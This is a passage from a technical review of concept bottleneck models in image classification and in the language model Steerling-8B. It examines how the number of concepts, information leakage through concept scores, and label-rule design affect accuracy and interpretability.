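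This comparison somewhat favors the concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Models* introduced a version of the bird data in which every bird of a species has the same concept labels, chosen by majority vote. If the newer experiments used those labels, as the count of 112 concepts suggests, a correction can reveal a feature that isn't visible in the picture. The comparison also doesn't include a black-box model. The standard model from 2020, which used the same type of image network, reached 82.5%, so the accuracy loss at the plateau may be around nine points.

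### Concepts taken from the network itself

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and the list may omit something the task needs. Several newer methods look for concepts inside a trained image network instead. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start with a frozen image network, a sparse dictionary of 8,192 features found in its activations, and a black-box "teacher", which is a small neural network trained on top of the same frozen network. They then build the list of concepts one at a time:

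1. Fit the teacher's outputs as well as possible with a linear combination of the concepts chosen so far, and call the remaining error R.
2. Find the images where R is largest, and the regions of those images that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. Among the features active in those regions, add the one whose activations best match R.

The process stops when accuracy on held-out images is close enough to the teacher's, when no candidate helps, or when progress stalls. The final label predictor trains on concept lists cut off at random lengths, so it works with the first k concepts for any k.

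| Task | Classes | Concepts chosen | Accuracy compared with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (Imagenette) | 10 | 34 | +0.3 points |
| Dog breeds | 10 | 37 | −1.8 |
| Animals and machines | 20 | 76 | −0.3 |
| Machines | 15 | 110 | +0.3 |
| Flowers | 102 | 166 | +1.1 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 447 | −2.2 |

The gaps are small partly because of the stopping rule, which keeps adding concepts until the gap closes. The number of concepts this took is more informative, and it does not simply rise with the number of classes. Seven kinds of skin lesion needed far more concepts than 102 kinds of flower. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak teacher.

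Most of the accuracy came from the first concepts added. On the everyday objects, the dog breeds, and the mixed animals and machines, models needed 27 concepts or fewer to reach 90% of their final accuracy. On skin lesions, the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90% and more than twice as many to reach 98%. For a model with a final accuracy of 95%, the 90% mark is an accuracy of 85.5%, which is 9.5 points lower.

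The number of concepts needed also depends on whether they are graded or yes/no. The concepts in the table have graded scores. A version with yes/no concepts needed 90 instead of 34 for the everyday objects, and 335 instead of 166 for the flowers, to reach about the same accuracy. Counts of graded and yes/no concepts are therefore not directly comparable.

A program names these concepts after the model has chosen them, and the names can be wrong. One feature labeled "fuel nozzle" also responded to what looked like chainsaw handles.

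CLIP, an image network, turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and its description. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) approximates each picture's list as a weighted sum of the lists for a few concepts, discards the remainder, and trains a linear label predictor on the sum. Average accuracy over 11 tasks was 87.0%, compared with 87.4% for a linear predictor on the original lists. Accuracy fell most on skin tumours, by 1.8 points, and satellite images, by 1.7, while on birds the bottleneck was slightly more accurate.

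In an experiment on three of the datasets, accuracy was already reasonable at 50 concepts and nearly levelled off at 300. Gong and colleagues found that the number of concepts needed did not depend on the number of classes. That would make sense if the concepts mainly serve to rebuild the image network's output, which is the same size for every task.

In both studies, the baseline uses the same frozen image network as the bottleneck. Comparing them isolates the accuracy lost by adding the concept layer, but a network trained end to end on the task might be more accurate than either model.

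### Why random concepts also work

Meaningless concepts can also produce an accuracy curve that rises and then levels off as concepts are added, so the curve doesn't by itself show that the concepts gradually cover what the task needs. Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, found that classifying images with long lists of random words is about as accurate as using long lists of relevant descriptions.

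Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) give a mathematical explanation in *VLG-CBM*. Suppose an image network describes a picture with two numbers, a and b, and two meaningless "concepts" have the scores s₁ = a + 2b and s₂ = 3a − b. A linear label predictor can recover a and b from these scores, because a = (s₁ + 2s₂)/7 and b = (3s₁ − s₂)/7. It can therefore make any prediction that a linear predictor could make from a and b directly.

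In general, let the picture's description have d numbers, and let each of k concepts be a random weighted sum of them. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a linear predictor on the concept scores can imitate any linear predictor on the original description, with weights w, with an expected squared error of at most

v(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k < d, and 0 if k ≥ d

where v is the largest variance of the description in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as concepts are added. With 1,000 numbers, 500 random concepts halve it and 1,000 remove it. The proof needs graded scores, since rounding them to yes or no would destroy the information that lets the predictor undo the mixing.

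High accuracy with hundreds of graded concepts is therefore weak evidence that their meanings matter. A better test compares them with the same number of random concepts. Stammer and colleagues compared their full method with picking features from the dictionary at random, and found that careful selection mainly reduced the number of features used. On the everyday objects, random picking also matched the teacher, but needed 185 features instead of 34. Averaged over all six tasks, random picking used 231 features and ended 2.1 points below the teacher, while the full method used 145 and ended 0.4 points below.

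### Concepts used per decision

A model can have a long list of concepts but use only a few of them for each class. To compare such models, Srivastava and colleagues count the nonzero weights in the linear label predictor and divide by the number of classes:

number of effective concepts = (nonzero weights) / (number of classes)

The effective concept count is the average number of nonzero concept weights per class. If every class uses every concept, it equals the total number of concepts. A model with a thousand concepts has an effective count of five if each class has five nonzero weights on average.

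VLG-CBM uses an object detector to check which concepts are visible in each training image. The paper that introduced it compared it with a layer of random concepts, first with five effective concepts and then averaged over six settings from 5 to 30.

| Task and image network | Random, at 5 | VLG-CBM, at 5 | Random, average of 5 to 30 | VLG-CBM, average of 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object), CLIP | 67.6% | 88.6% | 77.5% | 88.6% |
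| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object), CLIP | 18.0% | 59.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 60.4% | 40.1% | 66.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 75.8% | 73.4% | 75.8% |

Limiting each class to five concepts barely lowered VLG-CBM's accuracy in two rows, but lowered it by several points on the birds with CLIP. Accuracy with random concepts fell more in every row, so a low effective count does help to separate meaningful concepts from meaningless ones. It doesn't always separate them well, though. On the birds with ResNet-18, random concepts reached 68.9% with only five per class, while an established method with sensible concepts reached 53.5%. Presumably that image network already separated the species so clearly that a few arbitrary measurements were enough to tell them apart.

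When a user is shown only the five most important concepts, the model's prediction may still depend on others. Srivastava and colleagues took bird models trained without a limit on the number of concepts and deleted all but the five largest weights for each species. This changed the prediction for 49% of images in one model, 81% in another and 98% in a third. In VLG-CBM, which was trained with the limit, the prediction changed for 0.12% of images.

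The effective count is an average per class. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, instead count the concepts active on each image, and also check whether those concepts are really there. They measure precision, which is the share of active concepts that are correct:

precision = (active concepts that are present) / (active concepts)

The more common measure, the share of all yes/no concept predictions that are right, can mislead when few concepts are present. If an image shows 5 of 100 concepts, a model that predicts "no" for every concept is 95% accurate without finding any of the 5. The *Clarity* score combines precision with sparsity and final accuracy. Across the tested models, high final accuracy often came with low precision, and models with similar accuracy differed widely in how correct their active concepts were. In a human study, the combined score tracked people's trust in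 a model more closely than standard measures did.

Panousis and Marcos cite a human study by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in which people preferred explanations with only a handful of concepts. The study put the practical upper limit at about 32 concepts. In the Matryoshka model, stopping at 32 concepts instead of using the full list lowers accuracy by 1.4 points on the birds and 62.5 points on LAD. On a task like LAD, a model can stay within the limit without this loss only if each decision uses a small part of a longer list.

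### Boolean and linear label rules

So far, adding concepts has raised accuracy or left it about the same, but it can lower accuracy sharply if the rule for combining concepts is strict enough. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) drew random subsets of increasing size from two lists of more than 100 concepts, one for birds and one for CIFAR-10, and retrained several models on each subset. As the subsets grew, accuracy rose for models with linear label rules but fell for models with Boolean rules, such as "hooked beak and black wings and not striped".

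Their main results show the same contrast. The table compares a short list with the full list for 50 kinds of animal and 200 species of bird. Each model has one rule per class, except those in the last two rows.

| Label rule | Animals, 9 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 74.1% | 95.3% | 53.5% | 0.5% |
| Linear | 74.2% | 97.6% | 54.6% | 68.6% |
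| Small neural network | 74.5% | 97.5% | 56.1% | 70.4% |
| Two linear rules, chosen per image | 97.3% | 97.6% | 68.4% | 70.0% |
| Black box without concepts | 97.6% | 97.6% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

With 112 bird concepts, the Boolean model was no better than guessing among 200 species. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to rules that join concepts with "and", because one wrong concept makes the whole rule fail. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the bird model misread about 3.4% of concepts, or nearly four out of 112 per photograph. If errors at that rate were independent, a rule that needed 22 concepts to be right would hold for 47% of photographs of the correct species, and a rule that needed all 112 would hold for 2%.

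A linear rule adds up evidence, so a single error shifts the total but may not change the prediction. Suppose nine concepts distinguish two species, and the model reads each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A rule that requires all nine to be correct succeeds 39% of the time, while a majority vote, which is a linear rule with equal weights, succeeds 99.9% of the time. With three concepts, the strict rule succeeds 73% of the time and the vote 97%, so adding concepts makes the vote more accurate but the strict rule less accurate.

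The training method probably made the Boolean models more fragile. To limit leakage, De Santis and colleagues trained the label rules on true concept values and rounded the concept network's estimated scores to yes or no. The rules were therefore never fitted to the network's mistakes and could not give less weight to an uncertain concept.

Accuracy depends on how many concepts a rule requires and how reliably the model detects them, rather than directly on how many concepts are available. On the animal images, the Boolean model did well with 85 concepts, but a different Boolean model, which writes a new rule for every image, fell from 96.6% with nine concepts to 26.0% with 85. If each detection were 99.9% reliable, even a rule with 85 conditions would hold 92% of the time.

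### When a needed concept is missing

The short lists in the table have the opposite problem. With nine animal concepts, including "stripes", "flippers" and "paws", the Boolean, linear and neural-network rules all reached about 74% accuracy. More flexible rules barely helped, so the information in the concepts almost certainly limited accuracy. With 85 concepts, the linear rule matched the black box's accuracy.

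A missing concept can reduce accuracy much more for some classes than for others. If two animals differ only in their stripes, the model can't distinguish them without the concept "stripes", but its accuracy on other classes is unaffected. If the animals also differ in habitat and the concept list includes habitat, removing "stripes" may not reduce accuracy at all. A curve of average accuracy may therefore not show that the model fails completely on a few classes.

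A longer list of concepts doesn't help if it comes from a source that lacks the right ones. On the skin lesions, Stammer and colleagues used a dictionary trained on general web images. Their method chose 358 of its features and scored 12.4 points below the teacher. After they adapted the dictionary to the lesion images, the method chose 447 features and the gap shrank to 2.2 points.

Another way to recover the accuracy is to give the model several rules to choose from. In the row with two linear rules, a separate neural network selects which rule to apply based on the image. This raised accuracy from 74.2% to 97.3% with nine animal concepts, almost the same as the black box, and from 54.6% to 68.4% with 22 bird concepts. Each rule is still readable, but the choice between them is a small side channel, because it can separate two animals that have identical concepts. De Santis and colleagues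 acknowledge that the selecting network is itself a black box, so a user can see which rule it picked but not why.

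## How much of that accuracy the concepts account for

Some of a concept bottleneck's accuracy comes from leakage rather than from its concepts. Leakage is task information that a concept score carries in addition to the concept it is named for.

Suppose a model scores photographs for "curved beak" and gives 0.83 to one curved-beaked species and 0.91 to another. A person reads both scores as "probably a curved beak", but the label predictor can use the difference to distinguish the two species. Scores with two decimals have 101 possible values, so in the extreme case this one concept could identify 101 of 200 equally common species, for an accuracy of 50.5%. A yes-or-no value could identify only two of them, for an accuracy of 1%. The concept would still look perfectly accurate if all the curved-beaked species scored at least 0.5 and the others scored less.

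In this example, leakage makes the accuracy loss from the first split look half as large as it is. A prediction that used only one yes/no concept would be 99 points less accurate than a perfect baseline. The measured loss is only 49.5 points because the label predictor receives much more information than the yes/no value a person sees.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare the information in a model's score ĉᵢ for concept i with the information in the true label cᵢ:

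leakage of concept i = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)

Here y is the answer, I is mutual information, and H(y) is the number of bits needed to identify the answer, which is 7.64 for 200 equally common species. If half the species have curved beaks, the true curved-beak label provides 1 bit about the species. The extreme score above provides about 6.65 bits, so its leakage is 0.74. A second measure captures the extra information that concept scores carry about one another.

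Measuring accuracy alone may not reveal leakage at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple coloured shapes, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. When the predicted concept scores were replaced with the true values, one model still predicted every label correctly, but the other's accuracy was 67 points below that of a label predictor trained on the true values. The second model had been trained with a tenth of the first's weight on the concept loss, and its label predictor relied on details of the scores that the true values lack.

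Across many models of the bird dataset, the first measure correlated at 0.72 with the accuracy lost in this way, compared with 0.44 for an older measure. On skin lesions, the correlation was only 0.49. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) instead validates with synthetic data in which the researchers set the amount of leakage.

Both of Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures are near zero for "hard" models, which round each concept score to yes or no and train the label predictor on true concepts. "Soft" models pass on graded scores and leak more. Leakage also increases when the label rule is too simple or the concept list is incomplete. Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, so it probably inflates accuracy more when the list is short.

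These measures use the concept labels as ground truth. In the usual version of the bird dataset, all photographs of a species have the same labels, so a model could predict every concept correctly by recognising the species from the whole photograph and looking up its labels. Its measured leakage would be zero, even if it did this without detecting a curved beak or any other individual concept.

### The audit of the bird dataset

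Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) investigate this possibility in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*. CUB is the bird dataset from the previous section. For each photograph, one online worker originally recorded which of 312 attributes were present and how certain the worker was. The usual version keeps 112 of these attributes and sets their labels by majority vote within each species.

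The per-image and species-level labels agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were most certain about raises this to 84% but discards almost half the pairs. Some labels disagree because a bird's legs are out of view, and others because males and females have different plumage. Workers also make mistakes, such as describing the tail in a photograph that shows only the head.

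Bottleneck models match the species-level labels about 95% of the time. Someone who reported only what each photograph shows would probably match them less often, though the workers' mistakes make it hard to say by how much. So the models presumably infer some concepts from the species.

Saralajew and colleagues estimated how much information the concepts contain by training classifiers on the per-image labels alone, without the photographs. The best one identified 37.5% of species correctly, whereas reported accuracies for bottleneck models are commonly 70% or more. Parisini and colleagues did the same with the species-level labels and reached 100%. Whether the 112 concepts are enough to identify the species therefore depends on whether they are labeled per image or per species.

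A model can score above 37.5% because the labels contain errors and a photograph may show details that a yes/no label omits, such as how strongly a beak curves. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling. A model well above the band may be using legitimate visual detail, but its accuracy needs an explanation.

### Four routes into a concept score

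The audit identifies four ways in which information about the species can enter a concept score, and a way to close each of them:

1. Standard image networks can use most or all of the photograph for every concept, so the "curved beak" score may respond to the feet or the background. A network restricted to small patches can't do this.
2. All concept scores usually come from one shared list of features, so a pattern typical of a species can raise several scores together. Giving each concept its own features prevents this.
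3. A score is usually the product of the lengths of two vectors (one for the image and one for the concept) and the cosine of the angle between them. A long image vector can therefore raise many scores at once, however well it matches each concept. Using only the angle removes this effect.
4. If the species loss can adjust the concept network, it favours scores that help to identify the species. Training the concept network on concept labels alone stops this.

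The researchers measured how much species information the scores contained by freezing them and training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the species from them. In the experiments below, they closed the last three routes and varied only the size of the visible patch. The photographs were 224 pixels wide and labeled by species.

| Area visible to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
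|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Moving from the whole photograph to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points, to near the reference band. Leakage does not account for the whole drop, because a small patch also leaves out real evidence, such as the shape of the body, and the researchers had to change the image network to limit it to patches.

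With 33-pixel patches, once again letting the species loss adjust the concept network raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Shared features lowered both kinds of accuracy, perhaps because they work badly with angle-only scores. In a separate experiment on a standard bottleneck, removing vector length cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, a drop too large to attribute only to the removal of leakage.

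Even with 33-pixel patches and all four routes closed, the model's strongest response fell near the correct part of the bird 80% of the time for head concepts but 18% of the time for body concepts. The model often used the head, which is distinctive, to predict the colour of the wings or tail. After training on per-image labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, and species accuracy from the scores was only 25%.

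In an occlusion test of whether the scores depended on the named parts, the researchers blurred the relevant part of the bird and measured how far the concept score fell. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.44, which was 0.36 more than when they blurred a random area. They also tested a concept embedding model, a popular design whose scores run from 0 to 1. Its scores fell by only 0.03, barely more than for a random area, yet its species prediction changed in 19% of cases, and the concept scores would not have shown why.

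### Concept embedding models

A concept embedding model gives each concept a vector instead of a single number. As *Concept Embedding Models* describes, the network produces two vectors for every concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and estimates the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

p·v⁺ + (1 − p)·v⁻

A user sees p and can correct it to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. Both vectors depend on the photograph, so they can carry information about it that p does not show. In the bird experiments each vector had 16 numbers, so the label predictor received 1,792 numbers for 112 concepts.

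| What the label predictor receives for each concept | Birds | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| One graded score | 73.0% | 51.4% |
| A vector | 77.1% | 99.2% |
| Standard model without concepts | 73.4% | 99.3% |

Accuracy on the birds rose as the interface widened, although the list of concepts stayed the same. The vectors solved exclusive-or, which a linear rule can't solve from the two named concepts alone.

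Using 28 bird concepts instead of 112 hardly affected the embedding model's accuracy, which was still 76.8%, so most of that accuracy probably doesn't depend on the named concepts.

The audit's probes support this. An embedding model trained on species-level labels was 76.9% accurate, but a probe given only its concept probabilities reached 69.7%. With per-image labels, the model reached 67.5% and the probe 52.2%. Rounding those probabilities to yes or no lowered the probe's accuracy to 38.8%, close to the 37.5% from the true per-image concepts. A probe on the vectors recovered the model's full accuracy.

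With species-level labels, rounding the concept scores to yes or no made almost no difference to accuracy. These labels give each species its own pattern of concepts, so even yes/no scores can encode the model's species prediction. Rounding prevents a model from encoding extra information in the decimals, but the model can still predict the species first and fill in the concepts from that prediction.

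### The case for keeping some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a useful model often needs leakage. If a list of animal concepts omits "scales", a model restricted to that list may be unable to recognise reptiles. Incomplete lists are normal because labelling every concept a future task might need is rarely practical.

He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. First, the extra information must fill the gap left by the concepts. If R is the part of the model's representation outside the named concepts, then

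I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

which means that, once the concepts C are known, R says as much about the answer Y as the whole input X does. Second, the information about each concept must sit in the part of the representation that changes when a person corrects that concept. Otherwise the model could ignore the correction.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's error when all its concepts are set to their true values. This trains the label predictor to use corrected concepts, and the rest of the representation to supply information the concepts lack.

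He tested this on 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A low-leakage model, with a label predictor trained on true concepts, reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed numbers and the new loss reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about equally well, and gained accuracy when he corrected them. For each species, an average of 4.3 of its label predictor's five largest weights were on the same concepts as the low-leakage model's five largest. That overlap was 4.5 between two low-leakage models with different random starting points, and 2.0 when the larger model was trained without the new loss.

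Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that leakage can be harmful. Without the new loss, some leaky models stopped responding to corrections when they had only 22 concepts. With all 112, they did respond, though some only slightly.

The experiment shows that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable, but not how far its concepts explain its decisions. Two models can have the same five largest weights even if 500 smaller ones often determine the answer in one of them. Accuracy after corrections can also mislead. Parisini and colleagues found that in some concept embedding models trained with random corrections, the vector for a concept's true value contained more information about the answer than the vector for its false value. Correcting a concept in these models may therefore give the label predictor information about the species as well as the corrected fact. They found this difference on the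 birds dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others.

Missing concepts also explain only part of the low-leakage model's errors. Parisini and colleagues trained a small neural network on the true species-level values of 22 bird concepts, and it reached 83.6% accuracy. With perfect detection of those concepts, the missing ones would therefore lower accuracy by about 16 points. The low-leakage model scored another 36 points lower, apparently mostly because of errors in detecting the concepts it had. The leaky model's extra 26 points may come partly from compensating for such errors, so better concept detection could recover some of the same accuracy without leakage.

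How much leakage is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that a model without leakage can't explain the missing part of the task either, so a partial explanation from a more accurate model may be the better choice. Parisini and colleagues give a medical case where it may not be. A model recommends cancer treatment using concepts from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the score for tumour grade also contains hidden information about spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

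Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before attributing it to the concepts. That is the right rule for measuring how much accuracy a split loses. The 73.3% is the accuracy of 22 concepts plus a side channel, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the 22 concepts would be alone.

### The accuracy curve without leakage

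We can partly redraw the bird curve from the available results. The table includes De Santis and colleagues' linear label rules from the previous section, which were trained in a way that limited leakage. The studies used different image networks, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| What the label predictor uses | 22 or 28 concepts | 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|
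| A vector per concept | 76.8% (28 concepts) | 77.1% |
| Yes/no scores, with a linear rule | 54.6% (22 concepts) | 68.6% |
| Graded scores from 33-pixel patches | – | 42.8% |
| True per-image labels | – | 37.5% |

With vectors, the accuracy curve is flat and the concepts don't appear to reduce accuracy, since a standard model without concepts scored 73.4%. With yes/no scores, accuracy is about 27 points below that of De Santis and colleagues' black box at 22 concepts and 13 points below at 112, so adding concepts recovers about half of the loss. These figures may understate the loss, because the species-level labels let a model infer concepts from the species.

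When the evidence for each concept must be visible in the photograph, results are available for only one list length, 112 concepts. Accuracy is then around 40%, roughly 40 points below standard image networks, but label errors and the limits of small patches account for an unknown part of that gap. Showing how accuracy changes with the number of concepts would require repeating the patch or per-image test with shorter lists.

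We can't correct Chen and colleagues' more detailed curve from the previous section in the same way, because their models used graded scores and the existing results don't include leakage measurements at each list length. But short lists tend to leak more, and Espinosa Zarlenga found that removing concepts hurt accuracy more when training limited leakage. Without leakage, the curve would probably start lower and rise for longer, so a coarse split would lose more accuracy and each added concept would recover more.

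## A concept layer inside a language model

The concept bottlenecks in the last two sections classify images. Language modeling is harder, because the model must choose among about 100,000 tokens at every position, and no list of concepts covers everything that affects the choice. Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Madsen and colleagues built at the company Guide Labs, combines a long list of named concepts with two ways to handle whatever the list misses. Most of the published figures on the model come from Guide Labs.

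To make the list, the team had another language model tag 44 million short passages and merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, such as "state elections" and "Mediterranean cuisine". A classifier then labelled each passage of the training text with these concepts. In a small study, people saw the words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them. The list's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

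### From the hidden state to the output

The concept module sits between the last layer of the transformer and the output layer. At each position in the text, it works as follows:

1. The transformer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers that normally goes straight to the output layer.
2. A small network reads h and estimates a probability kᵢ for each known concept. Every known concept also has a learned list of 4,096 numbers, Kᵢ. Adding up these lists, each multiplied by its probability, gives k̂.
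3. A second network does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, with probabilities uⱼ and lists Uⱼ, which gives û.
4. The module calculates the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, which is whatever the concepts failed to reproduce.
5. The sum k̂ + û + ε goes to the output layer.

The finished model keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unlabelled ones at each position. People interpret an unlabelled concept by looking at the tokens it promotes most, as Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains.

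The output layer has a list of weights W_y for each token y. It multiplies these by the matching numbers in the sum and adds up the products (written with a dot below) to get the token's score. Because this step is linear, the score splits exactly:

score of y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 2.6, made up of 1.8 from the concept "football", −0.2 from "past tense", 0.7 from unlabelled concepts and 0.3 from the residual. If the model had missed "football" entirely, the residual would have been 2.1 and the score would still have been 2.6.

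The residual contains whatever the concepts miss, so the parts always sum to exactly h, even if the concepts are meaningless. In a finished model, the module therefore doesn't change the predictions. It can reduce accuracy only by changing how the rest of the network trains or by using computation that could have gone elsewhere.

What matters, then, is how much of each score the concepts supply. Madsen and colleagues measure this with absolute values:

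concept contribution = (|known| + |unlabelled|) / (|known| + |unlabelled| + |residual|)

Steerling-8B's concept contribution averages 87.6%. This figure combines named and unlabelled concepts, and it can make the residual look less important than it is. If the named concepts contribute +5, the unlabelled ones −4 and the residual +1, the concept contribution is 90%, but the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

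### The four training losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses, with equal weights:

- The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in randomly hidden tokens, and it generates text in blocks of 64 tokens.
- The concept loss compares the known concepts with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where, so the model combines its estimates into the probability that the concept occurs at least once, 1 − Π(1 − kₜ). If the estimates at three tokens are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.
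- The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce the part of h that the true known concepts leave over. If they did this perfectly, and the model detected the known concepts perfectly, the residual would be zero.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between k̂ and û, so that the unlabelled concepts don't repeat what the known ones already express.

The last two losses adjust only the unlabelled concepts, so they do not directly affect the transformer, but two other measures do. Training randomly drops part of the residual, which pushes the model to rely on its concepts. For much of training, the true concept labels also replace some of the model's estimates, which limits leakage in the same way as training a label predictor on true concepts.

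### Loss with and without the module

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. One was autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it, another was a diffusion model, and the other two added the concept module to each of these. For every family they chose four compute budgets, trained models of several sizes at each, and estimated the lowest loss the budget could reach. They then fitted curves of the form

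best loss = a × (compute)^α

A more negative α means the loss falls faster as compute grows. A second exponent describes how fast the best model size grows with compute. The irreducible loss, which comes from a separate fit, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives 90% intervals in parentheses.

| Model family | Exponent for model size | Exponent for loss (α) | Irreducible loss, in nats |
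|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 or 0.503 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

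The appendix gives two different values for the last size exponent. The diffusion losses are estimates of an upper bound, so they can be compared with each other but not with the autoregressive losses.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module adds a "small, fixed" offset. Their results are evidence that the offset doesn't grow with scale, but they don't show that it is fixed. In both pairs, the loss falls faster with the module, and the intervals for α don't overlap. Each tenfold increase in compute narrows the gap by about 2% of the loss for autoregressive models and 4% for diffusion models. If the trends continued, the models with the module would eventually have lower loss than the standard models. Their irreducible loss is also lower, by about 0.7 nats in each pair. This can hardly be a real advantage, since a standard model can in principle make the same predictions.

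A more likely explanation, which Madsen and colleagues also give, is that the concept list puts the smallest models at a disadvantage. The list is the same length at every model size, so the module makes up 89% of parameters when the transformer has 10 million, 18% when it has 800 million, and 4% in Steerling-8B. By their formula for compute, the module takes about two-thirds of the computation per token at the smallest size, so for the same compute budget that model can train on only about a third as much text as one without concepts. This disadvantage shrinks as models grow, which makes the curve steeper.

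It is also hard to say whether the offset is small, because Madsen and colleagues plot the losses at equal compute but don't state the offset as a number. Even a slight offset could matter, because loss falls slowly with compute. With an exponent of −0.060, a standard model would reach a 1% higher loss with 15% less compute, and a 5% higher loss with 56% less.

The listed compute budgets run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a factor of about 50 rather than the "three orders of magnitude" the team describes. The budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between 10¹⁹ and roughly 10²⁰ operations.

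Every run with the module used the same 33,732 known and 101,196 unlabelled concepts. The study therefore measures how the loss changes when a model goes from no concepts to about 135,000, at several model sizes. It doesn't show how the loss would change with a shorter or longer list.

### The forecast and the benchmarks at 8 billion parameters

Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest budget in the scaling study. Its final loss was 2.72 nats, close to the 2.61 that the fitted curve predicted. But Madsen and colleagues fitted that curve to models with the concept module, so the 0.11-nat difference is the forecast's error, not how much the module raises the loss. To measure that at this size, they would have needed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the module.

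Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, average 57.8%, which puts Steerling-8B about 11% below them in relative terms. The best of the six, OLMo 2, reaches 67.3%. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests. On six benchmarks, the tuned Steerling-8B averages 33.6% and five comparable tuned models average 45.4%, so Steerling-8B is 26% below them.

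These gaps can't isolate the effect of the module, because models with similar compute differ so much among themselves. In the list that Madsen and colleagues published in June 2026, three of the six models used about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B:

| Model | Average on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |

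LLaDA is the closest match in design, because it is also a diffusion model that fills in hidden tokens, and it scores 10 points higher. But its training data and methods were different, and some of Steerling-8B's weaknesses have nothing to do with concepts. Steerling-8B's main training run hid more and more tokens as it went on, and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, began to fall from about the midpoint. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. A second, much shorter run with a better schedule for hiding tokens and a better mixture of text raised the MMLU score by 17 points and the score on a test of school mathematics by 30.

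### The price of a strict bottleneck

The residual is a side channel, so Madsen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without it, the loss was higher throughout training. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible of four continuations, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost almost half of its advantage over chance.

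Some of that loss may come from the way the module saves memory. It builds the list of numbers for each unlabelled concept from 256 shared patterns, rather than storing each list in full. The hidden state in this experiment had 2,304 numbers, so the unlabelled concepts could reproduce only a small part of its possible variation.

In a separate test that kept the residual, storing the full lists raised the concept contribution from about 80% to 90% but did not change the language-modelling loss. The residual had evidently been compensating for the compression.

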